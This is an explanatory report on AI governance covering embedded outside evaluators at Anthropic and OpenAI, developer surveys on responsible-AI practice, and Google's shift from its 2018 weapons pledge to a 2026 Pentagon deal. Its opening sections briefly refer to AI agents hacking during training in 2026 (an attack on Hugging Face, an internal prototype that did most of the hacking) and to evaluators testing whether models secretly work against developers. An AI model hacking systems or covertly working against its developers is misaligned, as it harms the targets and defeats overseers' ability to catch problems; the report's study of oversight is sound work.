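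In October, Anthropic began giving independent evaluators inside access, starting with METR, which had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The evaluators are supposed to see this information on the public's behalf. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

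OpenAI made similar arrangements with four organisations in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The other two are the nonprofit Transluce and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. The table compares the four organisations' terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

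| Assessor | Access | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with internal tools | Confidential information, but METR can disclose that redactions took place |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, and anything learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it |
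| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and internal test results | Confidential information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. No assessor at either company can stop a release. They can only tell people what they found, so what the companies can remove from their findings matters a great deal.

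In November, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to every competitor. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

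Under OpenAI's terms, outside assessors could not have published much of what mattered in the summer of 2026. An assessor on Transluce's terms could not publish test results about an internal prototype like the one that did most of the hacking in July, although the board's Safety and Security Committee would receive the full report. If an employee had told Apollo about the ignored emails, Apollo could not have published this unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. Otherwise, it could only have reported that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Employees can be mistaken, and an assessor should check what they say, but this rule makes it harder to use information from the people most likely to know about a problem.

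Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce is taking no payment and will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, which should make it easier to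 tell whether the arrangements do deepen.

Even with limited access, an assessor who is present during training can see things that earlier outside testers could not. OpenAI notes that it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but many of these tests took place shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo gains work from this conclusion, but its point about the timing is right.

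Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies (as METR acknowledges), and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. A financial auditor with such ties would often have to step aside. METR has nonetheless shown some independence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Gyges's point about revocation is harder to rebut. Anthropic could end METR's access after a report it disliked, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. Ending access would be embarrassing, especially since Anthropic has pledged to the White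 House to work with independent evaluators, but nothing in the arrangement itself would prevent it.

### Does review become box-ticking?

A common objection to all these procedures, which developers also raise in interviews, is that people learn to fill in the forms and carry on as before. A team can write "privacy" in the first column of a table and use the third to describe what it already planned to build. A researcher can copy last year's statement of risks. As a company reviews more projects, it needs more standard forms and software, which make it easier to complete the form without thinking about the project.

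The GPT-4o release partly supports this objection. The update passed the formal checks, and only testers with no formal check to complete noticed that something was wrong. But the objection usually rests on the assumption that staff stop caring once they have a procedure to follow, and OpenAI's testers did care. The procedure failed because it gave their opinion no formal weight. OpenAI responded by adding, in effect, another formal check, making behaviour a reason to block a release.

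Stanford's results are some evidence against the objection that researchers treat ethics review as a formality. People who see it that way usually want a shorter review, but the Stanford researchers asked for more help in thinking about ethics and society. However, they said this to the people running the review. A count of the changes researchers made to their plans after the panel's comments would be more convincing.

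METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review because it expected the company to revise the report. METR (2026) set out the differences between the two versions of its review, so outsiders can trace some of what changed without relying on anyone's impression of having been influenced. But the changes were to a document, and a better risk report may lead to safer decisions or may only describe the same decisions more accurately.

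Nobody in any of these cases measured whether review reduced harm, which would be difficult because companies send their riskiest projects to review. Reviewed products might well cause more harm than others even if every review helped. A large company could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of its low-risk projects receive a full review, then comparing complaints and withdrawn features between the two groups after a year. The experiment would reveal little about rare disasters, which people worry about most, but it would show whether reviewers were catching ordinary mistakes.

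## What developers say and do: interviews, surveys and an experiment

Ethics reviews depend on developers to fill in the forms, run the tests and speak up when something looks wrong. Since about 2019, a growing number of researchers have asked developers how this works in practice. Most of these studies are about *responsible AI work*, the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and similar issues during development.

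### What 161 studies found

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. They searched the main computer science databases and journals in other fields, followed citations, and read every paper without generative AI. Their search ended in August 2025.

Most of the evidence comes from people describing their own work. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies, while 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of this kind. They know the field well but have some reason to see progress in it, so their positive findings deserve slightly more caution than their negative ones.

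Developers' attitudes and practices seem to have changed a lot around 2023. In earlier studies, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Those who found a biased result often did so by accident. In later studies, developers describe regular procedures for testing fairness, companies employ AI ethics specialists, and some people's performance targets include good documentation. Many developers now routinely use software toolkits that measure bias, which many participants in the earlier studies had never heard of.

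Some of this may reflect who took part, since a survey from 2019 and one from 2024 reach different people. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue.

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often rank responsible AI work below other AI development. The teams doing this work are short of staff and have to fit their tests into product teams' deadlines. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch, and some developers avoid it because other projects offer more resources. The problem is worse at start-ups, because a company that may run out of money in six months will rarely spend a month checking for bias.

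The complaint has kept appearing since 2019, including in studies that report progress, so it is hard to dismiss as grumbling, even though specialists in most fields think their own work deserves more money. The figure of 120 is the number of papers, not companies, and a paper can be included even if only a few of its interviewees complained.

Developers' knowledge has not kept up with their awareness either. Some developers in a 2022 study tried to remove bias from a model by deleting people's sex from the data. This seldom works, because a hiring model can still favour men if it marks down career breaks, which women take more often. Deleting the data also makes bias harder to find, since the team can no longer compare the model's results for men and women. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured. A team that does this learns very little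 about its model, even if it can report that the model passed some of the metrics.

Few of the studies cover generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed and stakes may create different problems. The companies whose agents caused the incidents of 2026 are therefore among those researchers know least about.

### Who developers think is responsible

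For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia. They divided responsibility among the powerful bodies that set the terms of a project, the users who decide what to do with the product, and AI systems that develop beyond their makers' control. The practitioners also accepted some responsibility themselves, but thought it was limited.

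The developers of the delivery robot could likewise say that managers set its speed, the supermarket sent it out at closing time, and the robot learned by itself to run along the shop fronts. All of this is true, but it leaves out what the developers were best placed to know, such as whether anyone had tested the robot near doorways. Even a developer with little power over a decision may be the only person who could have warned the people making it.

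Sometimes nobody has enough information to give a warning. Deng and colleagues describe how companies now assemble AI products from other firms' models and data. The model's maker may have no access to information about the people who use the finished product, and the product's maker may not know how the model was designed. In such cases, people who say "someone else was responsible for that" may be accurately describing how the work was divided.

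Developers have more authority inside their own companies than this might suggest. In 2022, interviewers spoke to 40 AI developers from around the world. Seventeen said they could pause a project, or pull part of a running system, to investigate a possible harm. Seven said they could not, 13 could only take the matter to a manager, and three were not asked. Few wanted much more power. Sixteen thought all developers in their role should be able to intervene directly, and 18 thought they should only be able to escalate. They reasonably worried that switching off a system already in use can hurt the people who rely on it.

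The forty developers were less good at noticing the authority they already had. Suppose a developer at a bank adjusts the software that freezes suspicious payments. A stricter setting stops 30 more frauds a week but freezes the accounts of 300 more innocent customers. If nobody has told her which matters more, she decides, and she may well think of it as tuning a parameter. Many of the developers described such choices as purely technical, even while listing many decisions they made alone.

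When the developers did recognise an ethical problem, they mostly turned to people they knew. Twenty-seven of the forty had been unsure at some point in the previous five years what the ethical thing to do was. When all forty were asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 named colleagues, 11 named managers and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned an ethics code. They had all volunteered to talk about ethics, so developers in general probably think about it less.

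### Raising concerns, refusing and leaving

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did next. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military use was the most common concern, raised by 17 people, at least five of whom had worked on navigation software for autonomous drones. Privacy, advertising and surveillance came next. People chose to take part because they had concerns, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are.

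The outcome of a concern depended heavily on how much of the company's business it called into question. One engineer reported an error in software that simulated construction cranes. The company wanted safe cranes as much as he did, so it investigated at once and found a data entry mistake. The same engineer also objected to a feature that would round off map coordinates and so deny some people insurance. He suggested that the software flag borderline cases for a closer look. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An employee of a payday lender objected to payday lending itself, but he never raised his concern because he saw no point in asking the founders to close the company.

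Some engineers succeeded in acting on their ethical concerns by not mentioning them. A machine-learning researcher was worried about a project on *face identification*, which works out who is in a picture. He told his managers that the team was too small for it and steered them towards *verification*, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. But this argument gave the managers no reason to avoid identification once they had hired more people.

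Open refusal occasionally worked too. An engineer on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not help rush out an update that could endanger patients. The company then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Others refused quietly. One engineer, told to build a system for getting past spam filters, deliberately built a bad one. This is risky as a general method, because colleagues may rely on the software without knowing that its author sabotaged it.

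Refusing or leaving work had mixed results. One engineer turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. Another resigned from a project and later heard that the client had cancelled it.

The need for income often stopped people from acting, especially those with families to support. One engineer found it easier to act after his father died, because the life insurance meant he no longer needed his salary. Foreign workers on H-1B visas may have to leave the United States if they lose their job and cannot quickly find another. Some people feared bad references, and a director told one interviewee that his career in the aid sector was "pretty much over". Hostile managers discouraged people from speaking up, and so did friendly ones, because people did not want to upset them.

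Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics programmes should spend less effort on helping engineers spot problems and more on helping them build the power, preferably collective, to fix them. The case of the OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests fits this conclusion, since they had already spotted the problem. But everyone who answered the survey had also noticed something wrong, so we can learn little from it about developers who never notice. The forty interviews from 2022 suggest that there are plenty of those.

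Researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo used a larger survey, with answers collected from 421 developers in 2024. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security feature that surveils citizens.

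Many decent people would write the software for a court-ordered ankle tag, which also restricts someone's freedom, so IT Brew reads too much into the second figure when it concludes that most engineers would ignore ethical problems. The figure for regret is harder to dismiss because it concerns projects that people had actually worked on.

The job market may have made it harder for developers to object since 2022. One of the engineers interviewed that year argued that developers had a special duty to be stubborn about ethics, because they could always find another job within a week or two. In 2026 Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that people were afraid they might not find another job at all. He added that very high salaries lead people to overlook ethical concerns. If he is right, threatening to resign has become less effective just as companies are giving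 their software more to do on its own.

### The experiment with the ACM code

Professional bodies have long tried to help by writing ethics codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for people who work in computing, adopted a code in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The code is meant to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it affects the decisions people make when developing software.

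The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers then split the participants into groups at random.

- The *code group* (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. They saw a short version of it and could open the full text.
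- The *control group* (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.

Everyone then worked through 11 scenarios in random order, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers based most of the scenarios on real dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum, over issues such as collecting users' data, honesty to customers and the duty to report a problem. Four came from an earlier study of business students.

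Two scenarios resembled famous scandals. In one, participants could write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to pollute less during inspections. In the other, they could copy work data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took its code home before he joined Uber. The table shows how many chose the dubious action.

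| Group | Would write the test-evading software | Would copy the data |
|---|---|---|
| Students, with the code | 5 of 29 (17%) | 0 of 29 |
| Students, without it | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Professionals, with the code | 21 of 49 (43%) | 5 of 49 (10%) |
| Professionals, without it | 21 of 56 (38%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether the students looked at the full code, and leaving out the two who had barely glanced at it did not change the result. In a statement published by the researchers' university, NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill said they were "unable to find any effect" on developers' decisions.

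The control group in this experiment had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics, and both might have had some effect. It also measured what people said they would do in an imaginary job, where they risked nothing by giving a principled answer. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that ethics codes don't work, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

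The groups were also small, as McNamara and colleagues acknowledge. By a rough calculation, groups of 49 and 56 professionals would reliably reveal an effect only if the code changed the answers of about a quarter of them. The experiment would probably have missed an effect of one answer in ten, which would still be valuable to a company with a thousand developers. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no difference.

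The experiment also leaves out some of the main uses of a code. An engineer can cite a code when she refuses an order, and a professional body can use it to discipline members, but neither can happen in a questionnaire. The experiment does give reason to doubt that the common practice of sending new employees a code to read will improve their decisions.

News stories may have more effect. After the scenarios, participants could say whether any scenario had reminded them of the news. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had chosen to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. But the experiment did not randomly assign students to hear about Volkswagen. Those who follow such news may care more about ethics, or they may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

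A striking number of professionals, 42 out of 105, would have written the software. Engineers at Volkswagen itself raised objections with management but did not take them to the authorities.

### Ethics washing

Critics often accuse companies of *ethics washing*, which means publishing ethical commitments to improve their reputation or avoid regulation, without changing what they do. Some developers fear they are taking part in it. In several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers worried that a lack of time and money was turning their work into a box-ticking exercise.

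The arguments that win support for responsible AI work can make this worse. Developers often persuade their managers by promising customer trust, a better reputation or fewer legal problems. But a manager persuaded this way mainly cares about what customers and regulators can see, and may pay for a fairness report and then lose interest in its findings. Regulation is another strong motive, but Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy the law without changing its products.

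Ethics washing is difficult to prove because it requires evidence about both a company's words and its conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) studies the words, using 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times, and "ethics" seven times. The article with the most uses of "ethics" announced the appointment of a compliance officer, and the word appeared there only because it had been part of his job title at Uber. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had labelled "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

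Wilfley and colleagues think the subject has narrowed, with safety and risk crowding out questions such as justice. The numbers show which vocabulary OpenAI prefers, but not that it neglects other questions, because a team can work on bias and call it safety, and a company may do useful work that it never describes in public. The numbers don't show ethics washing either. A company that hardly mentions ethics can't be accused of hiding behind the word, though it could hide behind "safety" in the same way. Testing for that would require comparing a particular promise about safety with what the company did.

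### Is there a "gap" between principle and practice?

Much of this research describes companies that adopt good principles but don't apply them when building products. The usual explanation is incentives, since companies make money by releasing products and developers get promoted for finishing them.

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that this picture is too simple. They interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They chose this field because its people are strongly committed to a social purpose, so commercial greed cannot easily explain what goes wrong.

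The interviewees used the same words for very different things. One, N, works on a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation, and assumes that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore doesn't use accounts or record internet addresses, and it has a button for leaving quickly. Another, E, searches the dark web and other sources for evidence of trafficking, and regards strict protection of personal data as a hindrance to that work. For E, privacy mostly means keeping the collected data secure. Both could sign a statement of principles promising to respect privacy and sincerely believe they were keeping that promise.

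Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can get lost. The table gives an example of each. The last column gives an inference from the examples about whether incentives would explain the loss.

| Where the concern gets lost | Example | Would better incentives have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees it | A, an investigator, had little to say when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling | Probably not |
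| Something else outweighs it | H, who works on supply-chain software, said that the business had to "drive revenue first" | Yes |
| The person can't act on it, or passes it on | D wanted to work closely with a tool's intended users, but had neither the money nor the contacts | Yes, if someone had funded the work |
| It gets into the design but doesn't last | F described tools that nobody continued after staff had left | Partly, since upkeep costs money |

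Incentives explain more of this than one might expect, given that the field was chosen to exclude them. Charities have incentives too, and one participant pointed out that the real customer of a non-profit project is its donor. Another participant, B, credited his team's careful fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Time and money also matter in nearly all the studies of ordinary companies.

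The first row differs from the others and is the strongest evidence against a purely economic explanation. Paying A a bonus for ethical conduct would not have made him think of profiling. K, who also built tools for the police but had an academic background, worried about biased data and surveillance without being paid to. While it is still choosing its data, a team like A's needs someone who knows what profiling does to people.

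Fourteen interviews are too few to show how often each kind of loss occurs. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also relied on what people told them and did not interview trafficking survivors, so they could not check whether N's chatbot makes anybody safer.

They recommend that teams record their reasons for design decisions, including decisions to leave something out. B's team, for example, considered photographing workers to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team decided against it because photographs could put the workers at too much risk. An auditor who looked only at the finished tool would not learn that the team had considered photographs. Such records would also help after an accident, when the first step is to find out who made the decision.

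Others have criticized the word "gap". Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, studied three start-ups and found that their principles and practices kept changing each other, whereas "gap" suggests that a company first settles its principles and then applies them to its products. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* adds that putting a broad value into practice always narrows it, often without any bad intention. It suggests asking how reversible the narrowing is, for instance whether the company responds to outside complaints.

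This describes principles such as "be fair" or "respect privacy" well, because they mean little until someone has to choose between two designs, but it fits definite promises much less well. Axon had told its ethics board that it would discuss risky technologies with the board while still considering them, but then gave it a few days' notice of the Taser drones. Anyone can compare that promise with what the company did, so "gap" is a good word for the difference.

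Giving up the word also carries a risk. If principles and practices are always changing each other, a company that breaks a promise can say its understanding of the promise has developed. Sometimes that will be true, but the people who relied on the promise are entitled to ask when that understanding changed, who changed it, and whether anyone told them.

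## Google's AI principles: a promise on weapons, from 2018 to its removal

In June 2018 Google promised not to design AI for weapons. It deleted the promise in February 2025, and fourteen months later it signed a deal that lets the US Department of Defense use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help its analysts get through the video from its 1,100 drones. It wanted software that would pick out objects in the footage, partly to better target strikes on Islamic State. Google won some of this work in September 2017. It worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal the contract.

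After the press revealed Google's part in Project Maven in March 2018, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). On this view, a developer who writes software for labelling drone footage shares responsibility for what the military does with the labels. More than 4,600 people signed the letter and at least 13 resigned, according to Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018).

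Executives replied that the software did non-offensive tasks and would help save lives. It might have saved lives by making analysts less likely to mistake a family's car for a truck full of fighters, but it could also help them find more targets.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) show that Google's business developers expected the revenue to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year. Both accounts could be accurate, because Greene was describing the current contract and the business developers were forecasting future revenue. But employees needed the forecast to judge how far into military work the company meant to go.

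On 1 June 2018 Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following March. Maven continued without Google, and US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

### What Google promised in June 2018

Google published its AI principles six days after Greene's announcement. The first part listed seven aims, such as being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and the second listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy. The table shows the words that limited each refusal and what remained of it after the February 2025 revision.

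| Refused in 2018 | Limiting words | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm" | Google could go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | The refusal is gone, but Google still weighs benefits against risks |
| Weapons and other technologies for injuring people | Injury had to be the "principal purpose or implementation", or the technology had to "directly facilitate" it | Gone |
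| Surveillance | It had to violate "internationally accepted norms" | Gone |
| Technologies that contravene international law and human rights | This had to be their purpose, and the principles of law had to be "widely accepted" | Google says its work will stay consistent with such principles |

Google could have argued that Maven complied with these rules. The software's principal purpose was to recognise objects, and an analyst and a commander reviewed its labels before any missile was fired. A signatory of the staff letter would have said that it directly facilitated injury. The text does not settle the question, and only Google judged whether its projects complied.

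Google also said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Its statement that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons" described its work in 2018 and did not commit it to anything later. In another version of the document, Google's *AI Principles*, the list of what the company refuses to do ends with a warning that the list "may evolve".

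Google called the principles "concrete standards", but Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. He had told employees he wanted principles that "stood the test of time", according to Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018). Google removed its list of refusals less than seven years after publishing it.

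### How Google applied the principles

Google set up three levels of review in 2018, all staffed by its own employees. A central team first assessed a product or contract, senior specialists advised on difficult cases, and a council of executives decided the hardest ones. The company published few of their decisions.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, later resigned over its military work. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) credits the principles with Google's decision to withdraw from the bidding. But Google also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract, and it was far behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, so it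 might have lost the bidding anyway.

Google's December 2018 decision on face recognition is better evidence. The company said it would not sell a general-purpose version until it had worked through the risks of misuse, even though competitors were already selling the technology and Google could have built it easily.

Google's attempt to get outside advice failed almost at once. In March 2019 it announced an external advisory council that included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 employees demanded her removal because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others thought a council on technology for everyone needed conservatives as well as liberals. Google dissolved the council in April, about a week after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Because the council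 never advised on anything, its failure shows only how little Google had prepared for it.

The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, raised a different problem. In late 2020 Gebru and co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from their training data. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so, such as learning who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them she would arrange a date to leave.

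Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers too late and had ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient. Reviewers commonly criticize papers for omitting relevant work, but they usually ask the authors to add the missing references.

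Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her old emails for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly, and she linked her dismissal to her criticism of the company. Both accounts may be partly right, since she could have broken a security rule while collecting evidence.

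Neither case involved weapons, but Google had promised in its principles to uphold "open inquiry". Large language models were about to become its most important product, and the people whose job was to find fault with such products could reasonably conclude that doing so was risky.

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The contract was a harder test of Google's promise about surveillance and weapons. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the companies agreed not to shut down their services or deny them to particular government bodies. Leaked training materials showed that Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, had access to tools for face detection and object tracking. Google has said that the contract is not aimed at sensitive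 or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

The principal purpose of a cloud contract is to store and process data, so Nimbus could meet the 2018 test even if some of the customer's uses did not. Google also gave up the simplest way to enforce its principles when it agreed not to deny its services to any part of the government. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, 5% of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter asking the laboratory to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

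### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven aims and four refusals with three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights under the second heading. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*.

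They first wrote that AI had been a niche research subject in 2018, but that billions of people now used it and countless organisations built products on it. This change is a good reason to rewrite the rule about weapons. Suppose an officer asks Google's model Gemini to rank 200 suspected fighters by importance, and another chooses targets from the top of the list. Gemini's principal purpose is to answer all sorts of questions, so the 2018 wording hardly applies to it. But Google could have fixed this by refusing particular uses of a general model instead of particular products.

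Manyika and Hassabis also pointed out that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published their own AI frameworks, which companies could increasingly rely on. These frameworks do not replace the promise Google removed. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

Their strongest argument was political. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to build AI that supports national security. Someone who welcomed the promise in 2018 could well have changed their mind after Russia invaded Ukraine. But this is an argument for supplying some weapons to some governments, and a company could accept it and still refuse to let a machine choose whom to kill.

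The two executives did not mention weapons or tell readers that the list of things Google would not do was gone. When an interviewer later asked whether he had compromised, Hassabis answered, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. The 2018 document included that test, but it also included the list, which Hassabis had helped to remove.

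Turner objects that weighing benefits against risks is not a principle, because people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Hassabis had given the opposite view for a book about DeepMind, saying that anyone who fixed clear rules for AI years ahead would "probably draw the lines in the wrong places".

The phrase "principal purpose" was out of date within a few years, which supports Hassabis. But Turner is right about what a fixed rule is for, since it is a bad time to start deciding what to refuse when a government is pressing for a contract. A company can meet both concerns by keeping its rules until it publishes better ones.

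### The Pentagon deal of April 2026

Google already had an agreement with the Pentagon when it negotiated over classified work in early 2026. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) says such work can include planning missions and choosing targets. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the two sides signed the deal on 27 April.

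The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

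*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said that the clause about surveillance and weapons imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, thought the terms were looser than OpenAI's, as far as anyone could tell from the small part of its contract OpenAI had published.

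Staff had tried to prevent the deal. About 250 people signed a petition that Turner wrote to Dean, who was by then Google's chief scientist. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had all signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and an internal review body. It would have barred Google's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person had appropriate control over each attack. By Turner's account, which is one-sided but detailed, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, and they had not done so when Google signed the deal.

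In late April, nearly 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They warned that AI makes mistakes and can concentrate power, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter eventually had about a thousand signatures, far fewer than in 2018, although Google had many more employees by then.

A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. Some employees had not heard of the letter. Pichai had less reason to worry about resignations than in 2018, and competitors had already signed similar agreements.

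Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It said publicly that it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reported that a spokesperson also repeated that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could have made this a condition of the deal, but the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to work without such conditions, so refusing might have been expensive.

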